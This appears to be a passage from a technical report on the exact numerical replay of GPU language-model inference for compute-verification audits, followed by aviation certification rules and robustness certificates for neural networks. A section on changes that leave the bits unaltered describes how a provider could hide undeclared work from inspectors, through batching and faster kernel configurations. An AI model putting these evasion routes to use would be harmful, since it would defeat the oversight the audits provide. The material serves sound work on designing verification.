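Three large server CPUs could do this in a day at ordinary speed. Imitating a GPU's rounding is slower, so Cankaya suggests multiplying the number of CPUs by at least ten, which gives about 30. For ten times as many batches, with texts of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates about 275 CPUs before multiplying to account for the slower rounding.

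The factor of ten is a guess and probably too low for existing software. Badash and colleagues' program took about 50 seconds to compute a matrix product of 137 billion operations, or roughly 3 billion operations a second. At that speed, the daily sample would need about 16,000 Apple M4 Pro processors. The program was not optimised, and a server CPU with 192 cores should be considerably faster, so the true requirement probably lies between the two estimates.

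Replaying the sample on the same type of GPU would be much cheaper. The 3,200 records contain about 19 million tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, handles about 100,000 times as many tokens in a day.

### Closed libraries, other chips and training

The emulator's one mismatch on the H100 came from nvjet, a family of closed kernels in cuBLAS. A few months later, Yang, Deng and colleagues reconstructed the arithmetic of cuBLAS by testing it from the outside (*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, 2026). In one test, they used a sum of 576 terms. The first term was tiny and the rest were zero, except for a large number and its negative placed side by side. They moved this pair along the sum step by step. At first the result was always zero, because the tiny number was lost to rounding when the library added the large one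 to it. When the pair reached position 192, the tiny number remained in the result. The library was therefore splitting the sum into parts of 192 terms and adding up each part separately.

They used the results to write their own kernels and compared them with cuBLAS on NVIDIA's GB300, using 110,813 random matrix shapes in FP16. The outputs were identical for 110,753 of them. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes leaves out the end of a long sum. For example, it added 8,648 ones and returned 8,640, because it had divided the work into nine parts of 960 terms and dropped the last eight. An auditor whose emulator added all the terms would have wrongly accused an honest provider using cuBLAS.

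The reconstruction also works for the GB200 and H100, and it covers cuBLAS versions 12 and 13. A new cuBLAS version could require new measurements. Yang and colleagues discuss the order of operations in attention but haven't rebuilt any attention kernels. Cankaya's emulator copies only one version of one attention program.

Most leading models use a mixture of experts, which the emulator doesn't yet support. Such models gave repeatable results in Cankaya's tests, some of which used texts of about 120,000 tokens. The only exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, because of the kernel for its 4-bit weights. Cankaya read the code that chooses the experts in one Qwen model and concluded that the emulator already includes every type of arithmetic needed. But the other requests in a batch help determine how many tokens each expert receives. If this changes the order of addition, the auditor may need the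 text of the whole batch.

Researchers have so far modelled the matrix units in AMD's chips, but not a complete language model running on them. *MMA-Sim*, by Xie and colleagues, matched two AMD and eight NVIDIA generations on more than a million random tests per instruction. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* adds an older AMD generation and checks its models on 10 million sets of random inputs. It also shows that AMD's MI100 adds four FP16 products and the running total exactly and rounds only once, correcting an earlier study's conclusion that the chip keeps three extra bits during the addition. The researchers had no access to AMD's newest generation. None of these projects covers the Google and Amazon chips on which Anthropic also runs Claude.

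Training is harder to replay than inference because some common kernels use atomic additions. DeepSeek used deterministic alternatives to train its V4 models. With those, exact replay of training should be possible in principle, without the large rounding logs described earlier, but neither Badash and colleagues nor Cankaya has tested this on a training run.

### Changes that leave the bits unaltered

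Exact replay can't detect a change that doesn't affect the bits. In Cankaya's tests, minor firmware updates and some CUDA updates didn't affect them, and neither did batch size when the model was reading long prompts. A provider could therefore hide extra requests by adding them to the batch at that stage.

Kernels can also run at different speeds and still give identical results. Yang and colleagues compiled a matrix multiplication in 6,304 configurations, and all of them produced the same bits. A provider could switch to a faster configuration without telling the auditor and use the time saved for undeclared work.

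Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that reads two compiled kernels and tries to prove that they always give identical bits. In tests on 51,152 configurations, it never wrongly declared two kernels equivalent. An honest provider could use it to show that a software update won't affect the replay of its records.

Batch-invariant kernels, such as those in DeepSeek-V4, make replay easier because the auditor doesn't need to know the batch size. But they also prevent the auditor from inferring the batch size from the results. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results do depend on whatever the inspectors want to verify. Someone trying to reproduce a benchmark score would instead want kernels whose results don't vary with such details.

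Kernels that give identical results on different GPUs raise the same conflict. Cooper and colleagues developed ReproFuse, which avoids the matrix units and uses standard FP32 instructions in a fixed order. In seven test cases, its matrix products were identical on the A100, L40S and H100, whereas the usual FP32 method never gave the same bits on all three. It also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. An auditor could replay these products on any of the three GPUs without an emulator, but could no longer tell from the bits which one the provider had used.

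Even a perfect match shows only that someone carried out the declared computation. The provider could have used the same chips for something else before or after, so the auditor would need separate evidence of how heavily the chips were used.

### What the provider has to disclose

Exact replay requires the weights, the custom kernels and the customers' prompts, which few companies would hand to an outsider, let alone to a rival country. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to keep them secret. Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and give the inspectors only signed hashes, while the provider keeps the data. The inspectors later choose random records, and the provider loads these into a computing environment with no outside connection. The environment reruns the computation and releases only the kind of result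 that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the records matched.

The hashes prevent the provider from rewriting its records later, but the proposal is a working draft and depends on guards, physical inspections and several layers of equipment. Both sides would also have to trust that the sealed environment won't leak secrets or give false results.

A failed match doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit, and the checking software can make mistakes. An innocent difference in the input can also cause a mismatch. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This alone caused up to 37.6 per cent of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs.

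If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon destroy an agreement, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheater could blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or cheating. Cankaya leaves the details of that procedure open in the draft and asks arms control experts for suggestions.

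## What certification and audit rules say about numerical reproducibility

Cankaya's inspection scheme is only a proposal, but aviation regulators already face a similar problem. A manufacturer trains and tests a neural network on one kind of computer and installs it on another, and the regulator has to decide whether the test results still hold. European guidance allows the two computers' outputs to differ at the bit level. The manufacturer sets a tolerance for the differences, records the tools and hardware involved, and shows that the installed network still meets its requirements.

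### EASA's tolerances

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is early guidance for manufacturers, not binding law, and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA distinguishes the trained model, which runs in the training software, from the inference model, which runs on the target computer. In moving from one to the other, a manufacturer should:

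- state how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's
- identify every conversion or optimisation after training, along with the software and hardware used for it, and check its effect on the model's behaviour
- assess any differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries
- test the inference model's performance, stability and robustness.

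The manufacturer does not have to compare platforms if it verifies all the model's properties on the target computer. EASA lets the manufacturer set the tolerance.

EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic and the Winograd algorithm for convolutions among the optimisations that a manufacturer may make after training. The manufacturer must confirm that it expects any effect on the model's behaviour to stay within the tolerance. Jia and Rinard refuted more certificates for Winograd than for any other method they tested. A manufacturer that compared outputs on ordinary test images would probably see only tiny differences and approve the change, but the trained model's robustness certificate could then be false for the installed model.

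A tolerance can close this gap if it is proved to hold for every permitted input and the winning class's score leads the next by more than twice the tolerance. Measuring the tolerance on test images isn't enough. EASA expects manufacturers to need special methods, such as formal proofs, to show that a model keeps its properties after the move, but it doesn't specify how a proof should treat rounding.

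EASA also suggests using mixed-integer solvers to search for adversarial test cases. This is less vulnerable to rounding than using them to issue certificates, because an engineer can check any example the solver finds by running it on the target computer, though the solver may still miss some examples.

The guidance is less helpful on GPUs. EASA says that existing rules for aircraft hardware don't account for GPUs' "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining", and that GPUs will need their own guidance. These phrases seem to refer at least partly to timing, which matters when a computer has to respond by a deadline. A GPU can produce identical bits on every run but take an unpredictable amount of time to do so.

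EASA lists "reproducibility" with items such as versioning and archiving in its objective on configuration management, but doesn't define it there. The accompanying advice is to keep the data sets, and the tools that transformed them, under version control. It doesn't mention the order of additions or the choice of kernels.

These expectations may change. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two newer documents. One is a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The other is a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, on which EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

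### Exact or approximate replication

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their August 2025 presentation to US regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now gives a later date, 31 December 2026, and still lists the standard as a draft. People who registered for EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) could comment on a draft, but the text isn't freely available.

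According to the presentation, the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. It will also exclude functions whose failure could have the most serious consequences.

Engineers at Airbus companies and researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, have published two interpretations of the draft's central requirement, "semantics preservation". *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) takes it to mean that the aircraft's computer should exactly reproduce how the model runs in the training software. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, including Pagetti, 2025) treats exact replication as one option and proposes a less demanding one based on tolerances.

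Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for describing a model. Each includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | What the description specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the formulas that approximate functions such as exponentials |
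| SL3 | The hardware unit for each operation, the rounding rule and the effects of the compiler |

Only SL3 guarantees identical outputs. The compiler can affect the output even when the source code specifies the order of operations. Some processors keep intermediate results at extra precision in their registers. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves a result to memory, the processor rounds it, which may change the final answer. To reach SL3, a manufacturer would have to reverse-engineer the training software and repeat the work for each new version.

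The alternative is to set the tolerance from the margin between the model's test results and its required performance. Valot and colleagues did this for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. On 4,288 test samples, the trained model's mean absolute error was 0.053, and the designer's limit was 0.07. If no output of the installed version differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, its mean absolute error can't exceed 0.07. They repeated the calculation for seven other measures and kept the smallest tolerance, 0.008. It came from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains, which was 0.841 when the required minimum was 0.83.

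They then compared several versions of the network with the trained model:

| Number format | Processor | Largest difference | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Intel server | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| FP32 | Intel server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| FP32 | Embedded PowerPC | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | Intel server | 0.002 | Yes |
| FP16 | Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
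| BF16 | Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | Intel server | 0.03 | No |

The FP64 version was hardly closer to the trained model than the FP32 versions. The trained model ran in FP32, and more precise arithmetic doesn't reproduce its rounding errors.

The tolerance of 0.008 is too loose because its formula uses the model's bias, the average error after positive and negative errors cancel out. Suppose a model is 0.05 too high on half the samples and 0.05 too low on the rest. Its bias is zero, so under the formula a difference of ε in the outputs can raise the mean squared error by at most ε². But if every output moves ε further from the truth, the increase is ε² + 0.1ε, which is more than 13 times as large for ε = 0.008. Using the average size of the errors instead of the bias gives a tolerance of roughly 0.003 for the helicopter network.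 FP32 still passes easily, but FP16 becomes borderline.

For a classifier, Valot and colleagues propose recalculating accuracy as if every score had shifted by ε in the most harmful direction. An image whose correct class leads only narrowly then counts as an error, and the manufacturer checks whether accuracy is still high enough.

This approach suits the weight estimator, where a difference of less than a millionth has no practical effect. It gives weaker support to a claim about every possible input, because the researchers measured the differences only on test samples. They acknowledge the test set may not be enough to check an implementation, and suggest future work could prove a limit on the differences or on the probability of exceeding it.

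### A safety profile for ONNX

A manufacturer also needs an unambiguous description of the model. Gauffriau and colleagues found that two training programs, Keras and PyTorch, pad images differently for max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image. When Keras pads the image to fit the patches, it adds values only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds the same number on opposite sides. An engineer who converts a model from one program to the other without noticing this gets a different function, even in exact arithmetic.

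ONNX, the usual format for exchanging models, leaves some of these details open. Its specification describes it as "runtime agnostic", meaning it isn't tied to one program for running models. Valot and colleagues say that ONNX's definitions of some operations lack critical details. They also place ONNX below SL1 because it records number formats but doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range.

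SONNX, a working group formed in 2024, is developing a safety-related profile, a subset of ONNX with precisely defined operations. The group had announced no release date when *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) described its work.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* presents some early results from SONNX. For each operation, the project provides a description in words, formulas and examples, followed by two formal specifications. The first defines the mathematical result, and the second describes a program that computes it. A machine-checked proof shows that the program matches the definition. Engineers can extract C code from the program.

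This could settle questions such as where padding goes, and the C code also specifies an order of operations. But the project's overview sets no limit on how far a computed result may be from the mathematical one, the gap that Murray exploited in Tobler and colleagues' certifier.

### Rewriting "verified robust at 0.1"

Robustness verifiers use VNN-LIB, a standard language for stating the property to be checked. Version 1.0, which many verifiers use in the annual competition, has no way to specify the number type, so a verifier can check the property over real numbers when the user meant FP32. In version 2.0, Roy and colleagues require a number type for every input and output, and allow a separate variant of the language for real arithmetic. They also recommend recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions used in each verification.

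Declaring a network as FP32 doesn't determine its results. VNN-LIB 2.0 takes the meaning of each operation from a separate definition of the model format, and the ONNX format has no formal definition yet. The certificate itself therefore has to specify the order of additions, the compiler and the hardware.

The claim "verified robust at 0.1" could, for example, refer to MIPVerify's results on MNIST. A more accurate version would be:

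MIPVerify reported that 9,562 of the 10,000 MNIST test images have no adversarial example within 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result applies to the network in real arithmetic, but the solver, Gurobi, used double precision with error tolerances. We have not bounded the rounding errors of the solver or of the network when it runs.

This wording makes no promise about any particular computer. A certificate for a deployed network needs stronger evidence and more detail. For a small network on an embedded processor, it might read:

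> For each image in the attached list, the network in file N (SHA-256 hash H) gives the same class for every 8-bit greyscale image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 25 of the 255 brightness steps. This applies to the C code that onnx2c version V generates from the file, compiled with compiler C and options O, and running on processor P. The options forbid reordering or merging operations. Every operation, including converting pixel values, uses FP32 and rounds to the nearest number. The verifier used the same order of operations and number format, and rounded its lower limits down and its upper limits up. If any of this changes, the certificate no longer applies until we verify the network again.

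The certificate gives the distance in whole brightness steps because 0.1 has no exact binary representation. The nearest FP32 number is larger by about 1.5 billionths, so two programs could count different inputs as within the distance. A change of 25 steps is about 0.098 and a change of 26 is about 0.102, so a limit of 25 steps covers every 8-bit image within 0.1.

The rounding rule also has to hold for extremely small numbers. If the processor or software replaces them with zero, as TensorFlow did in Murray's tests, the verifier has to allow for that.

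For a network on a GPU server, the certificate would also have to name the library versions, the kernels and the batch sizes. A certificate that covered any order of addition in standard FP32 arithmetic could omit most of these details and would remain valid after many software updates, but the verifier would probably certify fewer images.
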